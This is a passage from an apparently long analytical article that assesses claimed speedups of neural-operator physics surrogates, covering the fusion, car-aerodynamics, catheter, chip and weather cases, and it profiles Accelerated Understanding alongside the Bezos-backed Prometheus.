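McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a conventional solver, known as the baseline. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning did better, four that it did worse, and two that the results were mixed. Sixty of the 76 (79 percent) broke at least one of the two rules for a fair comparison, two may have done so, and 14 appeared to be fair. Those 14 tended to report smaller improvements.

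They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In seven cases the solver beat the network.

| Network | Problem | Published result | Result with a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier operator | Two-dimensional Navier–Stokes | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | One-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| DeepONet with a physics loss | Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
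| Learned flow solver | Two-dimensional Navier–Stokes | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |

The Fourier operator still had an advantage, but a smaller one. Unsuccessful networks may also be missing from the literature. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim treat this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Their review excludes weather, solid mechanics and several other areas, so its percentages may not apply to all of the company's markets.

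Researchers now have better evaluation tools. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues) offers standard datasets with hidden test sets, which make it harder to report only favorable results. *The Cost-Accuracy Trade-Off In Operator Learning With Neural Networks* (de Hoop, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares network designs with one another, and two of the same researchers have since added conventional solvers to the comparison. None of this work shows how many new papers follow the two rules.

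### The millionfold speedup in fusion

One of the 60 weak comparisons is the claim that a Fourier operator can predict plasma in a fusion reactor a million times faster than a solver. It first appeared in a workshop paper, *Fourier Neural Operator for Plasma Modelling* (2023). *Plasma Surrogate Modelling using Fourier Neural Operators* (Gopakumar, Pamela et al., 2023), a longer study that Anandkumar co-authored, repeated it.

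The network predicted how blobs of plasma drift outward across a square one metre wide, a simplified version of the bursts of plasma that strike a reactor's wall. The equations left out magnetic fields and electric currents, so they were close to those for an ordinary gas. The conventional solver was JOREK, which simulates instabilities in realistic reactor shapes. Each run took about 350 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), and the researchers kept 200 snapshots from it. The network made its prediction in 0.03 seconds on one GPU.

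On 48 cores, a full JOREK run takes about 7.3 hours, nearly 900,000 times as long as the network's prediction. But the network received the first 10 snapshots and predicted only as far as the 50th, which is a fifth of the run. An engineer starting from a new arrangement of blobs would need JOREK to compute those first 10 snapshots. If every time step takes equally long, this method reaches snapshot 50 only about five times faster than JOREK alone. The speedup could be much larger if the first snapshots came from measurements.

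For several blobs at different temperatures, the mean squared error was about 0.0001 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a typical error of about 0.6 percent of the full range. This average probably makes the network look more accurate than it is, because much of the square is nearly empty and easy to predict. The network smoothed out fine features. Its errors also grew later in the run, so the study concentrated on the first 50 snapshots.

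McGreivy and Hakim objected that the workshop paper didn't lower JOREK's accuracy to match the network's, and that JOREK seemed unusually slow for a two-dimensional problem with a 200 × 200 grid. They suspect that JOREK solves for all the grid points at once in each time step, when simple local updates would be faster here, but they didn't test this.

The speedup is also a poor guide to the break-even point, which would hardly change if the network were 100 times slower. Training on several blobs used 1,500 JOREK runs, which took 525,000 core-hours. Each prediction saves about 70 core-hours, so the network breaks even after about 7,500 predictions, or about 1,900 if JOREK had stopped each training run at snapshot 50.

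Gopakumar and colleagues also trained networks to predict later frames from high-speed camera images of MAST, an experimental reactor in Britain. The millionfold speedup doesn't apply to that work.

### The September 2026 cost-accuracy study

*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) is probably the most careful comparison so far. Stuart, a Caltech mathematician, helped Anandkumar develop the first neural operators. The study deliberately favors the networks by ignoring the resources needed for data and training, as if the user had an unlimited number of queries. It uses a Fourier operator modified to include extra information about local slopes, and it reports arithmetic operations and running time.

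| Problem | Solver | Network error | Fewer operations at similar error | Faster at similar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | Finite elements with multigrid | 0.5–10% | Solver | Network |
| Two-dimensional Navier–Stokes | Pseudo-spectral | Around 1% over a long rollout | No clear advantage for the network | Network, about tenfold |
| Air pressure on a car | OpenFOAM, a widely used engineering package | 12–13.5% | Network, against the finest mesh | Network |

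For errors smaller than the networks could reach, the solvers won on all three problems.

For Darcy flow, the network needed far more arithmetic than multigrid to reach the same error. It was still slightly faster on a conventional processor, and about ten times faster again on a GPU, because large matrix multiplications and Fourier transforms run efficiently on modern hardware. The multigrid solver ran on a single processor core, so some of the network's lead on the GPU comes from the hardware.

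More data and bigger networks brought diminishing returns. The Darcy error fell from 0.92 percent with 1,000 training examples to 0.49 percent with 8,000. If that trend continued, reaching 0.1 percent would take about 1.6 million examples. Increasing the number of Fourier weights about 18-fold lowered the error only to 0.47 percent.

For Navier–Stokes flow, the network was faster because it took fewer steps. On a grid with 64 points per side, the solver takes 128 time steps per unit of time, with four calculations per step, and all of them must run in sequence. The network covers the same period in one pass. Over a 30-unit rollout, its average error was around 1 percent. The 2020 Fourier operator had an error of at least 8 percent at the same viscosity and end time, though the two papers set up the task differently. Errors accumulated during the rollout, and training the network on two or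 three steps at a time slowed this but didn't stop it.

The car test is closest to commercial engineering. Huang and Stuart trained the network on 4,000 car designs to predict surface pressure. They ran OpenFOAM on six designs, varying the mesh and the number of iterations (the repeated corrections that bring the solver closer to a steady flow).

| Mesh cells | Iterations | Processor cores | Running time | Error |
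|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 million | 7,000 | 256 | 107 minutes | Reference |
| 22.4 million | 2,000 | 256 | 31 minutes | 12.1% |
| 3.0 million | 1,000 | 32 | 15 minutes | 18.2% |
| 0.44 million | 1,000 | 4 | 9 minutes | 25.9% |

The best network's error was 12.0 percent, about the same as that of the 31-minute solver run. The comparison is approximate because the network's error was measured against simulations from an existing dataset and the solver's against new runs. The network saves work by skipping the air around the car, so engineers can't use it to see the airflow behind the car. Its error was also much higher than average on some designs, and highest on a fairly tall car with sharp pressure changes over the hood.

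### Error that shrinks predictably

Refining a solver's grid improves its accuracy by a roughly predictable amount. In the Navier–Stokes test, halving both the grid spacing and the time step cut the solver's error about 16-fold and took about eight times the work. In Darcy flow, where the boundaries between materials are sharp, halving the spacing only about halved the error and took four times the work.

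An engineer can use this pattern to estimate the error without knowing the exact answer. On the heated ring from earlier, the simple solver left wave 3 at 0.449 of its height with 16 points and at 0.417 with 32. This solver's error falls about fourfold each time the spacing halves, so the remaining error should be about a third of the difference between the two results, or 0.011. Subtracting that from 0.417 gives 0.406, and the exact answer is 0.407.

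Refinement reduces error less predictably on complicated shapes. In the car simulations, the error also depends on mesh quality and the turbulence formula. Huang and Stuart point out that an engineer can still monitor a solver's progress, for example by checking whether the drag value settles.

A trained network gives no such control, because a finer grid doesn't correct what the network learned incorrectly, and aliasing can make the answer worse. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Operator Barron Regularity for Elliptic Equations and Application to Neural Operator Approximation* that, for certain steady-state problems, the best achievable error falls quickly as a Fourier-type network gets wider. But the result assumes inputs described by a fixed number of values, and engineers can't use it to determine how wrong a particular prediction is.

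### Checking and correcting predictions

One way to check a particular prediction is to compute its residual, as in a physics loss. For some problems, the residual limits how large the error can be. One example is the rod with small heaters and both ends in ice water, in units where its length and conductivity are one. If a predicted temperature profile is right at the ends and its residual never exceeds 0.01, its error can't exceed 0.01/8, or 0.00125. For turbulent flow, a small residual gives much less assurance, because small errors grow. This check doesn't work for the car network, because its output leaves out most of the quantities in the equation.

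A solver can also use the prediction as a starting guess. Many solvers for steady-state problems start with a rough guess and improve it until the residual is small enough, so a better guess reduces the number of iterations without making the final answer less accurate. Suppose each iteration shrinks the error by the same factor, and the solver has to reduce it from 100 percent to one part in a million. Starting from a prediction with a 1 percent error skips two of the six tenfold reductions, which saves a third of the iterations. If the final error only has to be 0.1 percent, the same prediction saves two-thirds of them.

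The time the network takes to run can cancel the time it saves. McGreivy and Hakim describe a plasma simulation in which a network reduced iterations by about 25 percent but made the program significantly slower overall. A solver that moves forward in time with simple local updates has no iterations to skip. An engineer could still check a long prediction by restarting such a solver from the predicted state at a few moments and running it briefly from each.

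Other hybrids use the network inside the solver. NumPEx's *Neural Operator Acceleration* proposes replacing some of the solver's most computationally intensive calculations with learned approximations, while the solver checks and corrects the results. The program switches between the two methods depending on how well the solution is converging.

A company could also send only doubtful predictions to a solver, but those solver runs would limit the total speedup, however fast the model is. If one query in ten needs a full solver run, the combined system can be at most ten times faster than the solver alone. The system needs a dependable way to recognize doubtful predictions, which Huang and Stuart consider essential for engineering use.

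### The company's accuracy and speed figures

As of early December 2026, Accelerated Understanding appears to have released no error figures or running times for its model. A prospective customer could test the model on past designs by running its usual solver at several resolutions and comparing the error and running time of each run with the model's.

Many customers could share the data and training costs of a broad model, an advantage Huang and Stuart didn't test because they trained a separate network for each problem. If those costs came to $50 million and each prediction saved $100 of solver time, the model would break even after 500,000 predictions. That is a lot for one engineering team but perhaps not for an entire industry. Extra solver runs to adapt the model to a customer's products would raise the break-even point.

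## Chips, energy, weather and other intended uses

In her 2026 essay in the journal *Dædalus*, Anandkumar argues that physics models could spare scientists most of the experiments that now hold discovery back. She compares discovery to finding a needle in a haystack, and says that a language model's untested proposals only make the haystack bigger.

The number of experiments a model saves depends on its accuracy. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate materials would work. Without a simulation, a laboratory has to test all 1,000 to find them. If a simulation predicts that 90 percent of the good candidates and 5 percent of the bad ones will work, the laboratory has to test about 59, of which nine work. If it predicts that half of the bad ones will work, the laboratory has to test 504.

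The main objection to her argument is therefore that a simulation is useful only to the extent that it matches reality. Anandkumar herself cites an AI project that announced 2.2 million new material structures. Experiments showed that many of the materials didn't function as predicted. Her remedy is to build the laws of physics into the model, which she says could reduce or even eliminate the need for prototypes. That claim goes too far for most products, because checking a design against an equation can catch a bad solution without showing whether the equation leaves something out.

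### The design loop

A model can also help engineers improve a design, not just accept or reject it. Latent Space reports that Anandkumar wants a single physics model to do both simulation and design. The usual procedure, called inverse design, works like this:

1. Simulate a candidate and give the result a score.
2. Compute how the score would change with each feature of the design, such as a length or an angle.
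3. Adjust every feature slightly in the direction that improves the score.
4. Repeat until the score stops improving.
5. Check the final design with a trusted solver, then build one and test it.

As a small example, take a strip with two circuit blocks on it, each giving off one unit of heat, and ice water at both ends. One block is at a distance a from the left end and the other is at the same distance from the right end. In the units of the earlier Green's function example, the peak temperature is exactly a, so moving the blocks toward the ends cools them. But a wire has to connect them, and the delay along a plain wire grows with the square of its length. A score that counts both, where lower is better, is

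score = a + (1 − 2a)²

Its slope is 8a − 3. At a = 0.45 the slope is 0.6, so reducing a improves the design. If each adjustment is a tenth of the slope, a goes from 0.45 to 0.39, then 0.378, then 0.3756, and soon settles at the best value, 0.375.

To find the slopes for 100 features instead of one, an engineer using an ordinary solver might have to change each feature separately and run the solver 101 times. A neural network consists of simple operations with known derivatives, so standard software can work backward through them and find all 100 slopes with about as much computing as a few predictions. This is probably what Anandkumar meant when she told Business Standard that the company's model gives "directional feedback" on ideas. Some conventional solvers can do the same with the adjoint method, but it usually takes extra programming.

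The final solver check matters because a design can score well in the loop either because it is good or because the model's error favors it. If 1,000 designs are equally good and the model's scores have random errors of about 4 percent, the top-scoring design will look about 13 percent better than it is.

### The anti-infection catheter

The best-documented use of the loop with a neural operator is the design of a urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder. Bacteria can swim up the tube into the patient. Zhou, Wan and colleagues, including Anandkumar, tried to stop them by changing the shape of the inner wall (*AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters*, 2024).

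Liquid in a smooth tube moves fastest in the middle and slowest at the wall. This difference turns bacteria near the wall to face upstream, and they then swim up the tube along the wall. The researchers first simulated a coating that keeps bacteria at least three micrometres from the wall, but it barely changed how far upstream the most successful 1 percent got. Triangular obstacles worked much better. Their slopes direct bacteria away from the wall, and the flow around their tips turns them back downstream.

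Four numbers describe the obstacles: height, base length, spacing and tip position. The researchers kept the spacing above half the width of the channel, because the swirls around closer obstacles weaken one another. They also kept the height below 30 percent of the width to avoid clogging.

For training data, they simulated 1,000 random shapes in a channel 100 micrometres wide. One program computed the flow, and another tracked simulated bacteria for 500 seconds at three flow speeds. The surrogate was Geo-FNO, a version of the Fourier operator. It maps the irregular channel to a simple line segment, applies Fourier layers there and maps the result back. On 100 test shapes, it predicted where the bacteria would end up with an error of about 4 percent. Each prediction took 0.005 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for the full simulation.

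The optimizer then made about 1,500 adjustments in 15 seconds. When it got stuck, it restarted from a randomly altered copy of its best shape. Its final design had obstacles 30 micrometres tall and 62 micrometres apart, close to the tallest and most tightly spaced in the training data. The tip was farther off center than in any training shape with that spacing, so the surrogate was slightly outside its training range. A full simulation of the final shape confirmed the prediction.

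The whole process took less than a day. In the study's preprint, *AI-aided Geometric Design of Anti-infection Catheters*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) put the time for a traditional solver at three days. But the network may have saved time without reducing the total computation. Generating the training data took 50 GPUs 10 hours, or 500 GPU-hours, while three days on a single GPU would be 72 GPU-hours. The simulations for the training data could all run in parallel, but an optimizer has to wait for each result before it tries the next shape. According to the published paper, other methods, including the adjoint method, could also have optimized the shape.

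The first physical test used flat channels under a microscope. Every bacterium the researchers saw swimming upstream eventually turned back downstream, and at most flow speeds, 70 to 80 percent of them left the wall at an obstacle's tip. But bacteria also gathered near a sharp corner, probably because the liquid there hardly moves, so the researchers rounded the corners. Anandkumar writes in an essay that the catheter needed only one set of experiments for validation. Those experiments also improved the design.

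For the main test, the researchers 3D-printed tubes with an inner diameter of 1.6 millimetres and turned the triangles into rings one millimetre apart. (The methods section says 1.6 centimetres, but the ring spacing fits the smaller figure.) A pump pushed liquid from a syringe through each tube toward a reservoir of *E. coli*. After an hour, the researchers cut each tube into two-centimetre pieces, cultured the liquid from each piece for 24 hours and counted the colonies.

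With no flow, the new tubes had about ten times fewer bacteria than smooth tubes at the same positions. At 8.9 millilitres an hour, they had over 100 times fewer. Adults produce 25 to 60 millilitres of urine an hour, but the researchers tested lower rates because contamination is worse when the flow is slow.

Most of that hundredfold reduction came from the triangles, which people had thought of before using the neural operator. Caltech's *Aided by AI, New Catheter Design Prevents Bacterial Infections* says that the optimization made the original triangles only another 5 percent more effective in simulations. Zhou and colleagues put the gain at about 20 percent over the shapes in the training data, probably because they used a different baseline. Either way, the study is better evidence for simulation in general than for neural operators.

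It also shows that an imperfect simulation can be useful. The simulated bacteria were tiny spheres without flagella, the whirling tails that real bacteria swim with. Zhou and colleagues say they used the simulations to guide the experiments, not to predict the results accurately. To pick the best shape, a model only has to rank the shapes correctly. The experiments lasted an hour, used one species of bacteria and involved no patients, so the most expensive part of testing a medical device is still to come.

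### Chips: heat, layout and materials

According to Summify, Accelerated Understanding is starting with semiconductors and energy. Dastin also mentions robotics and extreme weather. Medical devices are not among the company's stated first markets.

The most obvious physics problem in chip design is heat. Transistors give off heat as they switch, and packing them closer together concentrates it. Heat and electricity also affect each other, because a hotter transistor leaks more current, which produces more heat. Suppose a chip would produce 100 watts at the temperature of its coolant, each watt warms it by 0.3 degrees, and each degree adds one watt of leakage. Ignoring the leakage, the chip runs 30 degrees hotter than the coolant. With leakage, the temperature rise T has to satisfy

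T = 0.3 × (100 + T)

which gives about 43 degrees. A designer who computed the power first and the temperature afterward, without going back to correct the power, would miss those 13 degrees. A model that predicted both together could avoid this mistake.

Anandkumar told Business Standard that the question is how to lay out more and more transistors in less space without physics getting in the way. The strip with two blocks is a simplified version of this. A real chip has far more parts, and some choices are either-or, such as which of two blocks goes on top. Slopes can't guide that kind of choice directly, so a designer would need to combine the loop with another search method.

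Dastin reports that the company also wants to optimize a chip's materials with less trial and error in the lab. Choosing between known materials is easier than predicting the properties of a new one, because it mostly changes constants in the equations, such as α in the heat equation. Predicting a new material's properties means working out how its atoms and electrons behave, which involves the far harder Schrödinger equation. Even in a known material like silicon, the ordinary heat equation becomes inaccurate in parts narrower than a few hundred nanometres, because the vibrations that carry heat often reach an edge before they scatter.

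### Lithography and the unnamed chip makers

Earlier neural operators have helped with lithography, the manufacturing step that prints circuit patterns on a chip. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called resist. Many features are smaller than the wavelength of the light, so the light spreads and blurs the pattern. A square hole in the mask may print as a rounded blob. Inverse lithography starts from the desired pattern and works backward to find a distorted mask that prints it correctly.

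Anandkumar's essay says that neural operators produced better masks six times faster. It attributes this to progressive self-training, in which a model learns partly from its own earlier results. That speedup is much smaller than the 10,000- to million-fold speedups the essay claims for neural operators in many fields. But mask quality may matter more than speed, because a factory uses the same mask over and over.

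The lithography model did one specialized job and was not the company's new model. Summify says the company wants to work on both chip design and production, including designing a chip's digital and analog circuits together. The company hopes to find better designs than the industry's usual step-by-step process allows. Its work with unnamed chip makers doesn't appear to have led to a published design, a measured temperature or a comparison with existing design software.

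Chip companies seem to want this kind of tool. Costa's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* lists the equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA among the companies adopting Nvidia's Apollo models, which cover lithography and the combined electrical and thermal behavior of chips.

### Energy and what lies underground

Summify describes two kinds of work for energy companies. One is designing physical energy systems, which can use the same loop used for the catheter. The other is analyzing measurements to find geothermal energy or critical minerals, where the unknown is the rock.

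Measurements at the surface often fit several explanations. Dense ore, for example, slightly increases the pull of gravity above it, but a compact body one kilometre down gives the same reading directly overhead as one with four times the excess mass two kilometres down. One kilometre to the side, the reading falls to 35 percent of its peak for the shallow body but only to 72 percent for the deep one, so a second measurement there can distinguish them. Even with a complete gravity map, a wide, thin layer near the surface can look the same as a compact body below it. Geologists therefore add other evidence, such as seismic waves, and eventually drill.

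A fast physics model could compare thousands of possible arrangements of rock with all the measurements at once. It could also show where one more measurement would rule out the most possibilities. In geothermal exploration, the model would have to predict how heat moves and water seeps through rock. This seepage is called Darcy flow, and it is one of the problems in the 2020 Fourier operator paper. The company doesn't appear to have published any results on geothermal or mineral exploration.

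The closest earlier work is on storing carbon dioxide. Engineers pump the compressed gas into porous rock deep underground. It is lighter than the salty water already there, so it rises until it reaches a layer it can't get through, then spreads sideways. Engineers need to know how far it will spread and how much the pressure will rise, because too much pressure could crack the layer that holds the gas in.

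Pressure changes can extend for tens of kilometres, while the gas near a well responds to much smaller details. With 20 layers and a point every 10 metres, a grid covering a square 100 kilometres wide has two billion points. Spacing the points 500 metres apart reduces that to 800,000, and a 10-metre grid over a two-kilometre square around one well adds another 800,000. Gege Wen, Zongyi Li and colleagues combined coarse and fine grids in this way in 2023, using nested Fourier operators, and in her essay Anandkumar counts their work among the method's successes. Even a rough prediction can be useful here, as Grady and colleagues found with their earlier carbon dioxide model, which had a large error.

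Surrogates may suit underground work better than chip design, partly because underground work tolerates more error. If an engineer's estimate of how easily water passes through the rock could be off by a factor of ten either way, a 5 percent error in the model hardly matters. A thousand approximate runs that cover the possibilities are then more useful than one precise run. A chip designer knows the layout exactly and has less reason to accept such an error.

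### Weather and FourCastNet 3

Weather forecasting is the best test of whether a model matches reality, because forecasts can be checked within days. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of a weather model that Anandkumar helped develop. The model predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead on a global grid of 721 × 1,440 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, and makes longer forecasts by rollout. Most of its layers combine nearby points, as a conventional solver does, and the rest are the spherical layers described earlier, which cover the whole globe.

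The model also receives random noise at every step. Different noise leads to different forecasts from the same starting state, so the model can produce an ensemble with one pass per step for each forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast also produces ensembles, but it needs several passes per step because it is a diffusion model.

During training, FourCastNet 3 makes 16 forecasts at a time, and a score called the CRPS judges them together. For a single quantity at one place,

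CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the observed value − ½ × average distance between two forecasts chosen at random

If two forecasts give 8 and 12 degrees and the observed temperature is 10, the score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. If both forecasts give 12, the score is 2, which is worse. An ensemble whose forecasts are wrong therefore scores better when their spread reflects the uncertainty.

Scoring each place separately doesn't measure how the weather in one place relates to the weather in another. Suppose one forecast has a storm over two neighboring towns and another has calm in both. Swapping the two forecasts for just one town gives each forecast a storm in one town and calm in the next, but the score doesn't change. Bonev and colleagues fixed this by also scoring the waves that make up the global pattern. Partly as a result, the forecasts keep a realistic amount of fine detail, even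 30 days ahead.

The researchers trained the model on data from 1980 to 2016 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Training took about 90,000 GPU-hours in three stages, the largest of which ran on 1,024 GPUs for 78 hours. The model was too big to train on one GPU, so the researchers split both the network and the map among 4 to 16 GPUs.

The researchers tested ensembles of 50 forecasts on the weather of 2020. FourCastNet 3 was more accurate than IFS-ENS, the leading conventional ensemble, and nearly as accurate as GenCast. The spread of its forecasts was also close to their error. The comparison may slightly favor FourCastNet 3 because it was trained on earlier years of ERA5, the record the researchers treated as the truth.

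| Model | Time for one 15-day forecast | Hardware | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 1 minute | One Nvidia H100 GPU | 28 km grid, every 6 hours |
| GenCast | 8 minutes | One Google TPU v5 | Every 12 hours |
| IFS | About 1 hour | 96 AMD processors | 9 km grid |

Bonev and colleagues therefore report a 60-fold speedup over the conventional model. This is more credible than many of the speedups in the previous section because the network was at least as accurate as the slower program. The saving is about 5,800-fold if we count processors as well as time, though a GPU costs more than an ordinary processor. Anandkumar writes in her essay that FourCastNet is tens of thousands of times faster than traditional models.

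The training also pays for itself quickly. If an hour on a GPU costs as much as ten hours on an ordinary processor, training cost as much as about 9,300 conventional forecasts. A weather center that runs 50 forecasts twice a day would run that many in about three months.

FourCastNet 3 doesn't predict rain or snow, so it can't yet warn of floods by itself. Bonev and colleagues plan to add them. The model also needs an accurate starting state, which weather centers still estimate with the help of conventional models. Anandkumar writes that FourCastNet predicted Hurricanes Lee and Beryl several days before traditional models did, but that a few successes aren't enough for a scientific claim. She adds that some AI weather models miss events so rare that none occurred in their training data.

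Weather agencies use these models more cautiously than "adopted by forecasting agencies" suggests. In a 2024 presentation, Anandkumar described her team's model as deployed at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF says it runs Nvidia's FourCastNet every day for verification and comparison, along with models from DeepMind, Huawei and Microsoft. Its official AI forecasts come from its own system, AIFS, which began operating in February 2025 and added ensemble forecasts that July.

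These results all come from other models. Accelerated Understanding doesn't appear to have released any forecast scores for its own. FourCastNet 3 had decades of data tied to observations of real weather, an advantage that a chip model lacks. A model with a much finer grid might represent individual clouds, but ERA5 is too coarse to show how they behave, so the model would have to learn that from detailed simulations or from the equations.

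### Robotics

Robotics is the least explained of the company's intended uses. Dastin's article mentions it once, as something the same AI could power, and the company appears to have published no demonstration with a robot.

A physics model could in principle make predictions that a robot needs and can't get from its cameras, such as how soup will slosh in a bowl it is carrying or how a shirt will bend as it is folded. Contact between hard objects is more difficult to predict, because the force changes abruptly when they touch. If pressing on a glass adds 100 newtons of force per millimetre, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the predicted position changes the force by 10 newtons, about the weight of a full one-litre bottle.

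Speed is another obstacle. Many robot controllers update hundreds of times a second, which leaves only a few milliseconds for each decision. The small catheter network took five milliseconds per prediction, and a model spread over many processors would probably take much longer. The closest earlier result in Anandkumar's essay came from using neural operators to work out how to control a turbulent flow and reduce its drag, a task that doesn't involve handling objects.

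A large physics model might be more useful before the robot starts work. Engineers could use it to simulate thousands of bowls of soup and train a small, fast controller on the results. Errors in the simulation would carry over to the controller, so if the simulated bowl was less slippery than the real one, the robot might grip too gently and drop it.

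## The founders, the Prometheus offer and competing companies

Several other companies want to sell AI to the same engineers. The best funded of them, Prometheus, tried to recruit Anandkumar and Jenik about a year before the public heard of it.

### Amazon, Nvidia and Caltech

Anandkumar graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Cornell, according to Business Standard. She later worked as a scientist at Amazon, where she attended small AI summits hosted by the company's founder, Jeff Bezos.

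Nvidia hired her in 2018, and she spent five years there as a director, leading a team working on how to use the company's GPUs for frontier AI. During those years, her group at Caltech helped develop the first neural operators. Nvidia stood to benefit, since a method that moves engineering simulation from ordinary processors to GPUs gives it more customers.

Dastin reports that an early project sped up weather prediction while matching the accuracy of forecasters' usual computations. The results amazed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who presented Anandkumar's work on neural operators at the company's annual conference in 2021. She recalls telling Huang that AI could beat theoretical physicists at their own work. Huang wanted it to "eat all their lunches". She says Huang encouraged her to pursue the idea in the first place.

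Jenik, her husband, works on the systems that let many processors train and run a model together. A neural operator with trillions of data points depends on that work as much as on the mathematics. The couple started their company in early 2024.

### The dinner and the offer letter

In late 2024, Vik Bajaj discussed a collaboration with the couple over dinner in greater Los Angeles. Bajaj is a physicist, investor and biotech entrepreneur who had been an executive at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Dastin's account of the dinner is based on meeting records that Reuters saw.

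Bajaj later discussed an offer letter with them, entitled "Project Prometheus". Reuters saw a copy, which proposed these terms:

- Anandkumar could be the company's public face, a board member and the owner of its scientific vision.
- Jenik would be a board observer, who normally attends meetings but can't vote.
- The two of them together could get a 35 percent stake.
- Their combined salary would be $1 million a year, doubling to $2 million after three months of work.
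- Investors including Bezos would provide more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of financing through Series B, usually a startup's second large round.

The $2 billion was capital for the company, not pay for the founders. Dastin describes the offer as a pitch to lead Prometheus, but the reported terms don't include the title of chief executive, which Bezos and Bajaj now share.

Prometheus later reached a valuation of $41 billion, 35 percent of which is $14.4 billion. The couple's stake would probably have been worth much less, because each funding round creates new shares and reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If the $41 billion includes the $12 billion that Prometheus raised in its Series B, the new investors got about 29 percent of the company. That round alone would have reduced a 35 percent stake to about 25 percent, or roughly $10 billion. It is also unclear from the reported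 terms whether the 35 percent applied before or after the committed rounds, and how long the couple would have had to stay to earn it.

Anandkumar and Jenik kept building on their own. Dastin gives no reason, and Prometheus declined to comment. They may have decided partly to keep control, since they already had a company and a 35 percent stake would normally have left other owners with a majority.

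### What Prometheus became

Prometheus began in 2024 at Foresite Labs, a startup incubator. It became publicly known in November 2025, when the New York Times reported that it had $6.2 billion and that Bezos would run it with Bajaj. According to Fortune (2025), Bezos had not taken on such a large part in running a company since 2021, when he gave up the top job at Amazon. Goldman's *Jeff Bezos is putting $6.2 billion and himself as co-CEO* (2025), also in Fortune, says only that Bezos helped fund the company, though its title suggests he supplied all the money. GeekWire's *Bezos AI startup Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (2026) describes him as the largest backer of that first round.

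The $12 billion Series B followed in June 2026. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) lists Bezos, JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, DST Global and Arch Venture Partners among the investors.

Dastin says the company wants to build AI that can automate the manufacturing of complex physical systems. Its leaders put more emphasis on design and want to build an "artificial general engineer", a set of tools that takes an engineer from an idea to something a factory can make. GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos describes his $38B startup Prometheus for the first time* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Bezos called it "a very, very modern version" of computer-aided design. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) says the company isn't about robotics or automating factories, although its tools could help people design both.

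Bezos's main example is the jet engine. A new generation takes a thousand people more than ten years to develop, and he hopes to reduce that to five years, two or even one. In CNBC's interview *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj* (2026), Bezos said this requires simulating both the physics and the manufacturing processes on a computer. He added that some of the company's simulations already ran much faster than traditional ones on internal benchmarks, but gave no figures.

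Bezos was more specific at a Semafor summit in Menlo Park, California, on 17 November 2026. 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* on the Chinese technology site GeekPark, reports the claim that Prometheus can design an analog chip, a radio device or a valve in 12 hours, work that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. In calendar time, that would be at least 365 times faster. But Faisal (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO*, describes the 12 hours as the time needed to simulate the designs, which would be a smaller achievement. Neither writer reports whether anyone built the devices or how well they worked.

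宇航猿 also describes a test in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system, in a single prompt, to redesign it. The system compared several layouts, including a fixed-wing aircraft, and chose two rotors spinning in opposite directions on the same axis. It also worked out details such as the width of the blades for Mars's thin air. The result closely resembled the real helicopter, which is reassuring but is only weak evidence that the system can invent, because NASA's design has been public for years and the system may have learned it in training.

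According to the same article, these tools rely on neural surrogates for numerical simulation and a single model for several kinds of physics. Anandkumar and Jenik are building something similar. Prometheus adds design software and AI agents, and in November 2025 it bought General Agents, a laboratory whose AI can operate a computer in real time.

Prometheus had about 250 employees by November 2026, up from 150 in June. Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, was testing Prometheus's tools in two projects, but Prometheus had no date for a public release. Bezos put the total raised at about $14.5 billion, although the two announced rounds add up to $18.2 billion. The $12 billion round probably includes some earlier funding, as 宇航猿 reports.

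Prometheus may also profit from its tools by investing in companies that use them. In June, Hoffman reported that Bezos and Bajaj were raising money to buy industrial companies or build competitors to them, and then use Prometheus's models to improve production. Bezos told CNBC only that they might buy parts of companies. In November, Bezos said Prometheus would invest in some of the businesses that use its tools and would work openly with thousands of others.

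### Accelerated Understanding's own resources

Accelerated Understanding still doesn't appear to have named its investors or computing providers, and it hasn't said how much it has raised. Dastin reports that Nvidia didn't reply when Reuters asked whether it was backing the company. Huang's encouragement doesn't establish that Nvidia invested.

Computing alone could cost about $110 million a year, based on renting 2,500 accelerators at the $5 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. The company would need much less if it ran its largest inputs only occasionally, and a provider might supply hardware in exchange for shares. At that price, the $14.5 billion Prometheus has raised would rent 2,500 accelerators for more than 130 years.

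Bezos told CNBC that creating datasets, like buying computing, is a major expense. Accelerated Understanding probably has much less to spend, so it would have more to gain from a physics loss, which reduces the need for solver runs.

### Other bets on the physical world

The companies and approaches below often appear together in the news as "physical AI", but they produce different things.

| Company or approach | What the AI produces | Main source of its knowledge of physics |
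|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Understanding | Values of physical quantities across space and time | Solver data and governing equations |
| Prometheus | Designs for objects that factories can make | Its own simulations and manufacturers' tests |
| PhysicsX | Fast predictions for engineering jobs | Simulations, including many of designs it generates |
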